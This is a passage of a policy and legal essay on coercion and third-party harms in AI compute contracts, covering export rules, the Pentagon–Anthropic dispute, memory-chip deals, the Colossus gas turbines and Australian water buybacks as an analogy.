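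The Commerce Department pressures data centres mainly through their suppliers. If a data centre won't give information about its customers, the department presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The data centre can keep its customer list private, but it may then be unable to buy more chips.

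For a company ordering its first chips, this is close to an ordinary term of sale. Operators that bought chips earlier have a stronger complaint. The National Law Review notes that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes. Operators that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence or face limits on future exports. Before the rule took effect, they could serve those customers without a licence, so on Nozick's predictive baseline the government has threatened them. Whether the threat is wrongful depends on how far a country may regulate goods it has already exported.

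The pressure is lighter because officials, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), will review licence applications case by case, and because the rule does not cover the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips bound for the Emirates now need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. A company there has a strong reason to accept whatever terms lead to approval. The rule also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule had offered companies a similar exchange. To get the widest approval, a company had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

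### A supplier that limits its customers' customers

A company that dominates a market can pressure its customers without legal backing. Nvidia reportedly wanted the right to approve the tenants of cloud firms whose revenue it guaranteed. By Nozick's test, this was an offer rather than a threat, because a firm that refused would have kept its chips and lost only the guarantee. If Nvidia had instead threatened to withhold chips that a firm had already paid for, that would have been the same kind of threat the radar maker's supplier made.

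The hard case is a supplier's threat to refuse the firm's next order. The firm may have no comparable supplier, and so no "reasonable alternative" under Wertheimer's test. But a company can normally choose its customers, and no customer has a right to next year's chips. The travel agency lost its case for much the same reason.

Competition law can prohibit some threats that duress law allows. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the only daily newspaper in an Ohio town refused to carry advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. The Supreme Court held that the paper was trying to monopolise the market. The advertisers' consent did not matter because the law was protecting competition. Likewise, a cloud firm's willing acceptance of Nvidia's terms would not make them lawful. The same reasoning is of little help to a cloud firm whose supplier bars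 customers for reasons unrelated to competition, such as their safety record.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about an AI model, but the government could use the same powers against a company that owns chips. Anthropic's terms for military users of its Claude models ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

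Anthropic refused, and Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. He relied on two procurement statutes and a post on X.

| Power | What it allows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Orders that a company must fill ahead of others | Hegseth threatened to use it but did not |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Excluding a supplier from sensitive military systems because an "adversary" might sabotage them | Hegseth invoked it on 3 March; a district court set the designation aside on 27 August |
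| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Excluding a supplier because "any person" might manipulate the product | Hegseth invoked it on 3 March; an appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September |
| Post on X, 27 February | Hegseth claimed the power to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | The district court held that no statute allowed it |

Some of Hegseth's threats were more coercive than others. If the Pentagon had merely stopped buying Claude, that would have been hard bargaining. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and the district court agreed that he could choose among them. The ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic went much further, because it covered work unrelated to the military. Anthropic had good reason to expect that those companies would stay free to buy from it, so the ban was coercive by both of Nozick's baselines.

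The courts disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful. The Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found that the Pentagon had lawfully excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) attributes part of the difference to the statutes, since only § 3252 requires an adversary. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) quotes Judge Henderson, who dissented, as warning that a contractor must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

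On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

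Anthropic could afford to refuse, although it told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A small cloud company that earned most of its money from military contractors might well have signed. It would then have had to decide whether to sue its largest customer for duress.

The D.C. Circuit majority relied heavily on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, which lets the models refuse a task. The district court had found that the limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. If the majority's reasoning stands, a compute owner whose chips stop working without a signed licence could more easily face exclusion than one that relies on a written promise.

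The Defense Production Act would be a more direct problem for a foundation that has paid an owner to leave chips idle. The government could order computing time on those chips, and the act protects a company from damages for breaking a contract in order to comply. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied that protection to an aircraft maker that delivered airliners late after officials informally pressed it to put military work first. The chips might then not stay idle, and the foundation could have no claim against the owner. Its contract should therefore say that payments stop if the government requisitions the chips.

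### Agreements signed in the shadow of a law

Companies often accept a voluntary agreement because they fear a law. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing. The company will accept a voluntary agreement that costs up to $30 million if signing prevents the law from passing. If the chance falls to 5%, it will accept a cost of at most $5 million.

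Signers of the White House accord of 29 September 2026 agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). The reported terms place no limits on compute, whether through chips, training runs or data centres, and President Trump used the occasion to repeat his support for building data centres quickly.

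Segerson and Miceli's model would predict weak terms here, because the threat of a statute was weak. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development. But a statute would need the president's signature or a congressional override of his veto, and he was standing with the signers on the White House driveway. The companies could also lobby against a bill, and Anthropic had written its own. This was not coercion under any of the three tests. Anthropic had a separate reason to please the White House, since it had lost in the appeals court four days earlier, but that is not evidence that it was threatened.

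The Dutch government made a much stronger threat to its livestock farmers. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court struck down the system for permitting nitrogen emissions near nature reserves, which left farms that had relied on it without valid permits. In November 2022 the nitrogen minister, Christianne van der Wal, announced a generous offer for about 3,000 of the worst polluters and said compulsory measures would follow if too few accepted.

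The European Commission approved two buyout schemes worth €1.47 billion in May 2023. The more generous one paid up to 120% of a farmer's losses. In return, the farmer had to close the site permanently and promise not to start the same kind of farming elsewhere in the European Union. Well over a thousand farms applied before the second scheme closed in December 2024, though many later withdrew.

The best argument that the threat undermined the farmers' consent starts with the protections they gave up by signing. When a state takes land by force, it must prove that it needs the land, and the owner can ask a judge to set the price. A farmer who signs loses both protections, so the state gets the land without having to justify taking it. The state had also caused much of the farmers' weakness by issuing rules that its own court later struck down. Without a valid permit, a farmer could not expand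 and might struggle to borrow. On this view, she chose between two ways of losing the farm, and calling either one voluntary would be misleading.

The opposing argument is that every contract has some law behind it. Parliament may legislate on pollution, and a warning that it might do so gives farmers true and useful information. Dutch law requires full compensation for compulsory purchase, so a farmer who accepted 120% could do better than she would have under compulsory purchase. She could also refuse the offer and fight. Offers made without a threat had also achieved less. An earlier scheme for pig farms drew about 500 applications, and fewer than 300 of those farms closed.

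The figures do not prove that the threat worked, because the schemes paid different sums to different farms. The coalition that took office in July 2024 had ruled out forced purchase, yet farmers kept applying to the more generous scheme. Some were old, had no successor and would probably have sold to anyone who paid well.

On balance, a threat of legislation is compatible with consent if the legislation would be lawful, apply to everyone in the same position and compensate them for what it takes. The Dutch proposal came close to meeting those conditions. Hegseth's ban on contractors met none of them. It singled out one company for refusing and offered it no compensation.

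A government that wanted to pay compute owners to idle their chips could make a similar threat with fewer qualms, because five very large companies can defend themselves better than a family farm can. But a threat of legal compulsion works only while it has political support. Dutch farmers who closed their sites promised never to reopen them, whereas a chip owner with a five-year contract would be free to renegotiate after an election removed the threat.

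### When the owner makes the threat

An owner can also apply pressure by threatening to use its chips in a harmful way unless somebody pays. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) examines the general problem of a seller whose buyers suffer if a rival gets the object. The seller can then charge people who receive nothing, and may earn most by selling to nobody.

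Suppose an owner has one cluster to lease, and two rival developers want it. Developer A would make $1 billion from the cluster and developer B would make $0.8 billion. Each would lose $3 billion if the other got it. The owner tells each developer that if it refuses to pay, its rival will get the cluster.

| What the owner does | A pays | B pays | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases to A | $4 billion | Nothing | $4 billion |
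| Leases to nobody | $3 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |

A will pay $4 billion for the lease, its profit plus the loss it avoids. B pays nothing because it suffers its loss anyway. If the owner keeps the cluster idle, each developer will pay up to $3 billion to avoid its loss. The owner earns more by keeping the cluster idle whenever the total harm to the losers is greater than the winner's profit.

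In this model, the harm never happens, but the payers hand over as much as they would have lost. A foundation that pays owners to limit access to their compute could face the same problem. An owner who can credibly threaten harm can charge based on how much harm the foundation fears, instead of asking only for lost rent. If the foundation publishes an estimate of the damage a dangerous AI model would do, the owner can use it to set the price.

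The result depends on the owner being able to commit to carrying out the threat. Harstad's model of a forest owner who waits to be paid shows what happens when the owner cannot commit, and a simplified version applies to chips. Suppose an owner could earn *M* by leasing to a reckless developer, and a foundation would pay *P* to prevent the lease. Preventing it is worth *V* to the foundation, and the interest rate is *r*.

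The owner will wait only if the foundation is likely enough to pay soon. If the foundation pays at a yearly rate *b*, waiting is worth *bP*/(*r* + *b*) to the owner. Setting this equal to *M* gives:

*b* = *rM*/(*P* − *M*)

The foundation, in turn, pays only if the danger is pressing enough. If the owner signs the reckless lease at a yearly rate *c*, the foundation gains *V* − *P* by paying now and *rV*/(*r* + *c*) by never paying. These are equal when:

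*c* = *rP*/(*V* − *P*)

With *M* at $40 million, *P* at $60 million, *V* at $100 million and *r* at 5%, the foundation pays at a rate of 10% a year and the owner signs the lease at a rate of 7.5% a year. The lease comes first 43% of the time. If *P* rises to $80 million, the lease comes first 80% of the time, because the foundation pays the larger sum only when the owner is more likely to sign. In this model, the foundation would never pay if the owner never signed the harmful lease.

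Whether such an owner is making an offer or a threat depends on its plans. If it had already agreed terms with the reckless developer, its proposal to cancel for a payment is an offer on Nozick's test, because the foundation would otherwise suffer the harm. If it invented the plan to get money, it is making a threat. Under the *Restatement*, such a threat is improper if the resulting deal is unfair and the threatened act would harm the victim without significantly benefiting the person making the threat. A foundation could use that rule to recover its money, but it would have to prove what the owner had intended.

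A foundation can protect itself better before it pays. It can announce one price, based on the rent the owner's chips earned in earlier years, and one closing date, after which it will not pay. The owner then gains nothing by waiting or by making its plans sound worse, if it believes the foundation will keep to the date. Keeping to it may be difficult, because a foundation that cares about the harm will be tempted to pay late. A government has a simpler remedy, since it can ban leases to developers who refuse safety testing. The owner could not then lawfully carry out its threat, and nobody would have to pay it to refrain.

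## People affected who have no part in the agreement

When a cloud company leases a cluster to a developer, both expect to gain, and because both agreed, neither can fairly complain about the bargain. A family living beside the cluster's generators did not agree to the lease, so the companies' consent is no reason to dismiss the family's complaints.

A contract can hurt people without wronging them. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, but argued that the losers have no right to be spared that loss unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. A start-up outbid for chips by a richer rival is in a similar position. Economists also distinguish losses caused by price changes, where one side's loss is mostly another side's gain, from losses such as illness caused by smoke, which benefit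 nobody. Causing illness is the more obvious wrong, but a higher price can also be a wrong if the sellers rigged it.

### Who can sue over someone else's contract

Courts normally let only the parties enforce a contract, and they will not cancel one merely because it hurts an outsider. The main exception lets outsiders sue to enforce a contract that the parties meant to benefit them. In *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859), Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised to pay the money to Lawrence, whom Holly owed the same amount. Fox didn't pay, and New York's highest court let Lawrence sue him.

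An identifiable group that a contract is meant to help cannot always enforce it. The US government paid companies to hire disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles, and the residents sued when the jobs did not appear. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), California's highest court ruled against them, partly because the contracts required the companies to refund the government rather than compensate the residents. A university that is promised time on someone's spare chips would therefore be safer with a clause that names it and lets it sue.

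The holder of a conservation easement can enforce it, and if the holder fails to, the public usually depends on the state's attorney general. A county in Wyoming gave up an easement on a ranch in 2002, and a local resident sued to restore it. In *Hicks v. Dowd* (2007), the state's supreme court held that he had no standing but invited the attorney general to look at the case again, and the attorney general then sued. Illinois law also lets anyone who owns land within 500 feet of the restricted property enforce a conservation restriction.

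Competition law gives outsiders a stronger position, because people injured by an illegal agreement can sue the companies that made it. Under *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), federal law limits damages mainly to direct buyers. A laptop buyer usually can't recover federal damages from a memory maker that overcharged the laptop's manufacturer. She can ask for a court order to stop the overcharging, and many states let her claim damages under their own laws.

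### Customers, small developers and universities

A developer's customers have a contract with the developer, not with the owner of its chips. If SpaceX ended Anthropic's lease, a hospital that used Claude might find the service slower or unavailable, and could complain only to Anthropic.

Some buyers of computer hardware have already lost supplies they were expecting. W5 Technologies, an Arizona company that makes military communications equipment, ordered servers in the winter to meet a deadline in May. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reported that the supplier said the servers were on their way, then diverted them to a "more important order". W5 found replacements and met its deadline. Framework, which sells personal computers, had to reduce the memory in machines that customers had already ordered because its suppliers had pulled out.

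Universities suffer mostly through higher prices, since a fixed grant buys less computing when rents rise. A grant of $1 million bought about 500,000 H100 hours in January 2026 but, after rents rose, only about 333,000 in August. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, estimated that the American government's pilot programme for researchers provides computing equal to about 5,000 H100s. The sample contract for a cluster of 50,000 chips would leave twice that many chips idle.

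A foundation that paid owners to leave chips idle would add to this pressure, and most of the effect would fall on users it did not mean to restrict. Suppose it idles 100,000 chips that were in use and factories cannot make more, so users must give up 100,000 chips. Large developers rent 80% of the chips and cut their use by 0.2% when the price rises by 1%. Small developers and universities rent the other 20% and cut their use by 1.5%. The two groups' losses are in proportion to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the large developers and 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 for the small users, so the small users lose about 65,000 of the 100,000 chips. The elasticities are invented, but a foundation that wants to slow the largest developers should expect something similar, because those developers can best afford to pay more.

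The foundation could reduce the effect by reserving some of the idle chips for university research, as long as it could check what the researchers were doing. The American pilot already relies partly on cloud credits and other resources donated by companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. These gifts cost the donors more as rents rise.

### OpenAI's memory-chip deals

A contract for memory chips can alarm people who have no part in it, even when it may not bind its signers. DRAM is the short-term memory in phones, computers and servers. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control 95% of the world's DRAM supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips, so the makers have to divide their factory capacity between HBM and ordinary memory.

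On 1 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced partnerships with Samsung and SK to supply Stargate, its data-centre programme. Samsung and SK Hynix planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". Makers cut chips from wafers, which are discs of silicon. The announcement included no price, duration or duty to buy. DIGITIMES, citing Korean outlets, described the document as a letter of intent. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025) called the agreements "initial deals" that would require up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029.

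Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40 percent of global DRAM* compared OpenAI's projected demand in 2029 with DRAM capacity several years earlier, about 2.07 million wafers a month. If capacity grew by half to about 3.1 million wafers, OpenAI's share would be 29%. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* correctly stresses that OpenAI had no enforceable duty to purchase, but "locked up" is too strong for a letter of intent.

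Memory prices did rise steeply afterwards, but they had been rising before.

| Period | What happened to prices |
|---|---|
| Year to the third quarter of 2025 | Ordinary DRAM rose 171.8%, according to the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the makers |
| September 2025 | Spot prices were nearly three times those of a year earlier |
| 1 October 2025 | OpenAI announced the partnerships |
| Mid-October to early December 2025 | A 32-gigabyte memory kit in Tokyo went from around 17,000 yen to more than 47,000 |
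| November 2025 | Samsung raised the price of some server memory by up to 60% |
| Late 2026 | Some memory chips cost ten times as much as a year earlier |

The first two rows cover months before the announcement, so the deals cannot have started the rise. Cyprus Mail's *Chip crunch* (2025) attributed it to the makers' move towards HBM, widespread replacement of old servers and computers, and better phone sales than expected. Frightened customers were also ordering two or three times what they needed. Reuters also reported that makers had been planning to stop producing an older type of DRAM. Suppliers' stocks had fallen from at least 13 weeks' worth in late 2024 to between three and eight weeks' worth by July 2025.

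The deals may well have made the shortage worse. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron that same month that they would take as much memory as it could deliver at any price, although Reuters did not link their orders to OpenAI. OpenAI's spending cuts in 2026 offered a partial test. PC Gamer's *Report claims OpenAI spending cuts have hit memory prices* found little sign of cheaper computer parts. PC Gamer's *TrendForce says DDR5 RAM kit prices have fallen sharply* reported that retail memory kits had become cheaper, but that industry sources had told the research firm TrendForce that the contract prices large buyers pay had not moved. Either OpenAI's orders had not been holding prices up or other buyers took the memory it gave up. Nobody seems to have published an estimate that separates the deals' effect from other causes, so the evidence supports at most a contribution of unknown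 size.

Binding contracts have since taken over. Memory makers have committed up to 70% of their capacity to long-term agreements, mostly of three to five years, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). A Citi analyst told the Hindustan Times that customers now have to prepay 25% to 30% of the cost. A small manufacturer that can't raise the deposit has to compete for the remaining capacity.

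OpenAI's Sam Altman defended the priority for data centres in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* reported his argument that memory in personal computers often sits unused, while data centres could share it among many tasks. He may be right that the same chips would do more work in data centres, but faster chatbots for other people don't compensate a family that can't afford a laptop.

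Buyers have sued the memory makers but not OpenAI. *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that on 14 November 2026, Judge Noël Wise of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss a suit by 17 consumers and small businesses. The plaintiffs allege that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron conspired to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM from October 2022, three years before OpenAI's announcement. Their evidence includes long-term contracts for HBM that the makers signed while refusing similar contracts for ordinary memory. The makers replied that competitors naturally watch one another closely, but Wise answered that the allegations were closer to coordination.

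The ruling does not establish that anyone broke the law, and appeals judges threw out a similar case in 2022. Competition law also offers only a narrow route, because the plaintiffs have to prove that the makers agreed with one another. If each maker separately decided that AI companies were better customers, the plaintiffs would lose, however much they had overpaid.

### The gas turbines at Colossus

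Neighbours of a data centre can be hurt directly as well as through prices. In 2024 Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in south-west Memphis, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood founded by freed slaves. The grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment that needed no air permit for the first 364 days.

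In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. The mayor had said only 15 were running, but thermal images showed 33 giving off heat. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and Memphis already had poor air. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation that the charity represents, gave notice in June that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. In July the county approved 15 turbines, with pollution controls and a combined capacity of 247 megawatts.

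The two sides also disputed the harm. Tests that the city commissioned found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen by 79% since xAI arrived, while the average had changed far less. Neither result shows how many people the turbines made ill. Supporters pointed to jobs and taxes, and the city council set aside a quarter of its property-tax revenue from the site for neighbourhoods within five miles.

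The lease to Anthropic in May 2026 changed who benefits from the site, but the same people live beside it. SpaceX had failed to make Colossus 1 work well for its own models, so Anthropic probably uses the chips more heavily than SpaceX did. Although the site now gets more of its power from the grid, heavier use still makes the turbines more likely to run. SpaceX's published summary of the agreements includes no term about emissions.

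Residents could not have used the lease, but the Clean Air Act protects them by letting a person harmed by illegal pollution sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice. In February 2026 the NAACP gave notice of another suit, over 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power the newer Colossus II.

A contract to leave chips idle at Colossus 1 would help people living nearby, who had no part in it. Switching off 50,000 of the site's GPUs would cut power use by about 75 megawatts, equal to 30% of the capacity of its permitted turbines. If the excluded developer then rented chips at another gas-powered site, people living near that site would breathe the pollution instead.

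### The people a restriction is meant to protect

The largest group of outsiders is everyone who might be harmed by the AI systems that a restriction is supposed to prevent. They benefit if the owner keeps its promise, usually without knowing that the promise exists. If the owner breaks it, they are unlikely to have a claim under the contract.

A water company in New York state contracted with the city of Rensselaer to supply its fire hydrants. When a building caught fire, the company failed to provide enough pressure, and the fire destroyed a nearby warehouse. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the warehouse's owner could not sue the company. The city had made the contract for its residents' benefit in a general sense, but the company had not agreed to be liable to each of them for fire damage.

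A court would probably treat a limit on training the same way. Suppose a company promises a charity that it will not train any model using more than 10^26 operations, then trains one anyway, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. The charity can sue for breach of contract, but the hospital would have to rely on negligence or product liability law and prove that the company's conduct caused the attack.

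Outsiders also have no say if the parties loosen the limit, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with theirs. A restriction can even harm outsiders. If a supplier refused to rent chips to a careful developer and rented them to a reckless one instead, it would increase the danger without breaking any agreement.

### What water buybacks did to Australian towns

The Murray-Darling Basin, in south-eastern Australia, has the fullest record of a government paying willing owners to give up a scarce resource while their neighbours objected. From 2008 the federal government bought water rights from irrigators who chose to sell, and left the water in the rivers. The Basin Plan of 2012 aimed to cut water use by 2,750 billion litres a year, about a fifth of what users had been taking. The government bought rights to roughly 1,200 billion litres a year and sought much of the rest by paying for more efficient irrigation.

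The sellers took part voluntarily, although some were short of money after a long drought. In *Key Findings from a Survey of Sellers to the Restoring the Balance Programme*, Wheeler and Cheesman (2013) reported that about 60% had sold only part of their water and continued to farm. About 30% had sold all of it and left farming, and the rest had sold all of it and farmed without irrigation.

With less water available, other irrigators who buy some each year, such as rice and dairy farmers, had to pay more. The government's agricultural economics bureau, ABARES, estimated in 2020 that water recovery had raised the average price in the southern basin by about A$72 per million litres. When farmers left a shared channel, fewer remained to pay for its upkeep. Channel operators may now charge a departing irrigator up to ten times the annual access fee, which makes sellers bear some of that cost.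 Shops and packing plants lost business when farms grew less, and they had no water rights to sell.

Estimates of the damage differ greatly. A 2016 study by the consultancy RMCG, for a group of local water interests in northern Victoria, estimated that the region lost A$550 million of production a year and about 1,000 jobs. The Murray-Darling Basin Authority, which administers the plan, also found serious effects in small towns in the northern basin, such as Dirranbandi and Warren. It recommended lowering the water recovery target there from 390 to 320 billion litres, and the government did.

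Economists who doubt the larger figures say many studies assume production falls in proportion to water use, although farmers can switch crops, water more carefully or buy feed. Kirby, Connor and colleagues (2014), in *Sustainable Irrigation*, found that water use fell by about 70% during the drought, while the value of irrigated production fell by only about 20% after adjusting for price changes. Wheeler, Xu and Zuo (2020) studied why farmers left the basin between 1991 and 2011 and found that rising temperatures, commodity prices and local unemployment mattered more than water trading. Their data end before most of the plan took effect, so they can't rule out later damage.

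The critics are probably right that buybacks explain a minority of the basin's long decline in farm jobs, since machinery and drought were already reducing them. But the average for the basin can differ greatly from the effect on a small town that lost a large share of its water in a few years. ABARES' price estimate is the firmest of these findings because it depends on how much water left the market, not on guesses about how each town would have fared without buybacks. A compute programme could avoid some of this dispute by recording rents, research use and local employment before it signed its first contract.

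### What would help outsiders

Consultation can change a programme if it happens early. In October 2010, irrigators in the town of Griffith burned copies of a proposal to recover 3,000 to 4,000 billion litres of water for the rivers of Australia's Murray-Darling Basin, and the final target was lower. But a South Australian royal commission concluded in 2019 that politics had improperly influenced the target, at the expense of the rivers and the people downstream who depend on them. In Memphis, the county held its public hearing on the gas turbines at xAI's data centre in April 2025, after they had been running for months.

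A community benefits agreement gives local groups enforceable promises, usually in return for their support. The NAACP's 2026 *Community Benefits Agreement Template* for data centres would bind a developer and its successors from construction until the site closes. Residents and workers would hold a majority on a community board, and the developer would have no vote. The board alone would decide how to spend a community fund. The developer would publish its energy and water use every year, pay for annual audits and commission an independent study of the site's impact every five years.

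If such an agreement had covered Memphis from the start, xAI would have had to disclose its backup generators and fuel, which might have shown early on how many turbines were running. It would still not have given neighbours control over the lease to Anthropic. The template requires consent before a party transfers the agreement itself, but the site's operator could rent out computing without transferring it. The template also gives rights only to the parties and their successors, so a resident outside the coalition would have none. The developer chooses the auditor, although it has to consult the board.

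Older agreements show how much depends on enforcement. In 2005, the developer of Atlantic Yards, a large project in Brooklyn, signed an agreement with eight groups, some of which had financial ties to the developer. The agreement called for an independent monitor, but the developer never hired one.

A holder with public duties can protect people who are too numerous or too distant to negotiate. But the Wyoming case shows that even a county may give up the rights it holds. A compute contract should therefore let a second body, such as an attorney general, enforce it if the holder will not. That body should also have to approve any change that loosens the limits.

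Publishing an agreement's terms is the least expensive way to help people outside it. If OpenAI, Samsung and SK Hynix had released their letters of intent, other memory buyers could have seen how little was binding. Publication also has risks, because competitors can use published prices to coordinate, and an owner can use a foundation's estimate of harm to demand a higher payment. The parties could publish the restrictions, the exit rights and the names of those who can enforce them, and give the prices only to an auditor.

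Some critics would go further and give every affected group a veto. If ten groups were each 90% likely to agree, all ten would agree only about 35% of the time. Groups would also have a reason to hold out for payment, as the last owner to sign an assurance contract does. Rivals could pose as affected groups to block a useful restriction. In Australia, a veto for each irrigation town would have left less water in the rivers and harmed downstream communities that wanted it. Parliament took a partial step in 2015 by capping water purchases at 1,500 billion litres. The government then relied on irrigation works that cost more than twice as much per litre recovered. Parliament lifted the cap in 2023, and the government set aside A$300 million to help affected communities.

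*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, describes the alternative to a veto. Under a property rule, nobody may take what a person has without her agreement. Under a liability rule, others may harm her interest if they pay a sum set by a court or another public body. A liability rule suits the dairy farmer who pays more for water, or the researcher whose grant buys fewer chip-hours, because money can replace most of what they lose. It suits Boxtown less well, because money does not restore someone's lungs. An enforceable limit on emissions is better there. Compensation would be useless after a catastrophe that left nobody to pay or be paid, so the people exposed to that risk need a limit that a chip owner and its customer cannot waive.
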